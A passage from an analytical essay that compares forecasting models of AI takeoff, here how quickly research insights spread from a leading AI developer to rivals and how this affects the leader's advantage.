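|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Fully shared | No lag | A company working alone on a fifth of the research gains 1.7-fold instead of 8-fold |
| Fogelson and colleagues | Fully shared | Same yearly gain for everyone | With half shared, catching up takes 5.7 years instead of 3.4 |
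| Gan's model | Shared gradually | 10.6% of the gap closes each month | Slower copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time |
| *AI 2027* | Steady spying, then one theft of weights | 6 months behind, later 2 | Without the theft, DeepCent is further behind and OpenBrain can afford a longer pause |
| AI Futures Project's later model | Kept private | No rivals | If 30% of insights come from outside, a 10-fold speed-up becomes 7.3-fold |
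| *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* | Shared on purpose | 67% reaches secret projects | 14% if researchers can't leave |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Leads fixed, but rivals may see them | Lead of Δ | A smaller or more visible lead makes teams less careful on average |

Assuming that developers share all their ideas is a reasonable approximation for a takeoff that lasts a decade. Rivals matched most of the famous advances of recent years within 4 to 12 months, so ignoring the lag would misdate their progress by at most a tenth of the takeoff. For a one-year takeoff, the same approximation would leave out most of the leader's advantage.

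The recorded lags before insights leaked are evidence against any model in which useful insights stay private for years, including Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, in which a leader accumulates secret insights. But these records leave out any insight that never leaked.

The assumption that insights spread after a delay of several months fits the records best. The gap of 3 to 9 months in *AI 2027* was a good forecast, roughly matching the estimates for open models in late 2026. But those gaps also reflect differences in chips and data, so a modeler who used six months as the delay for insights alone and also gave the follower fewer chips would count part of the follower's disadvantage twice.

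A single decisive theft has less support, since no public evidence shows that a rival has stolen the weights of a leading model. But a theft like the one in the story would only need to happen once, and we can infer little about the risk from a few years without a known case.

Rivals might not catch up with a leader even if all of its insights leaked. In RAND's model of competing blocs, a leader's advantage can also come from how widely it has deployed AI and how much hardware and capital it has accumulated, and under some conditions the gap becomes essentially permanent.

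The assumption with the least evidence is how a follower's lag changes when progress accelerates. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research speed rises about 17-fold between early 2026 and August 2027, while DeepCent's lag falls only threefold, even with the help of a stolen model. To keep OpenBrain's lead in ideas from growing, DeepCent would have needed to cut its lag from six months to about 11 days.
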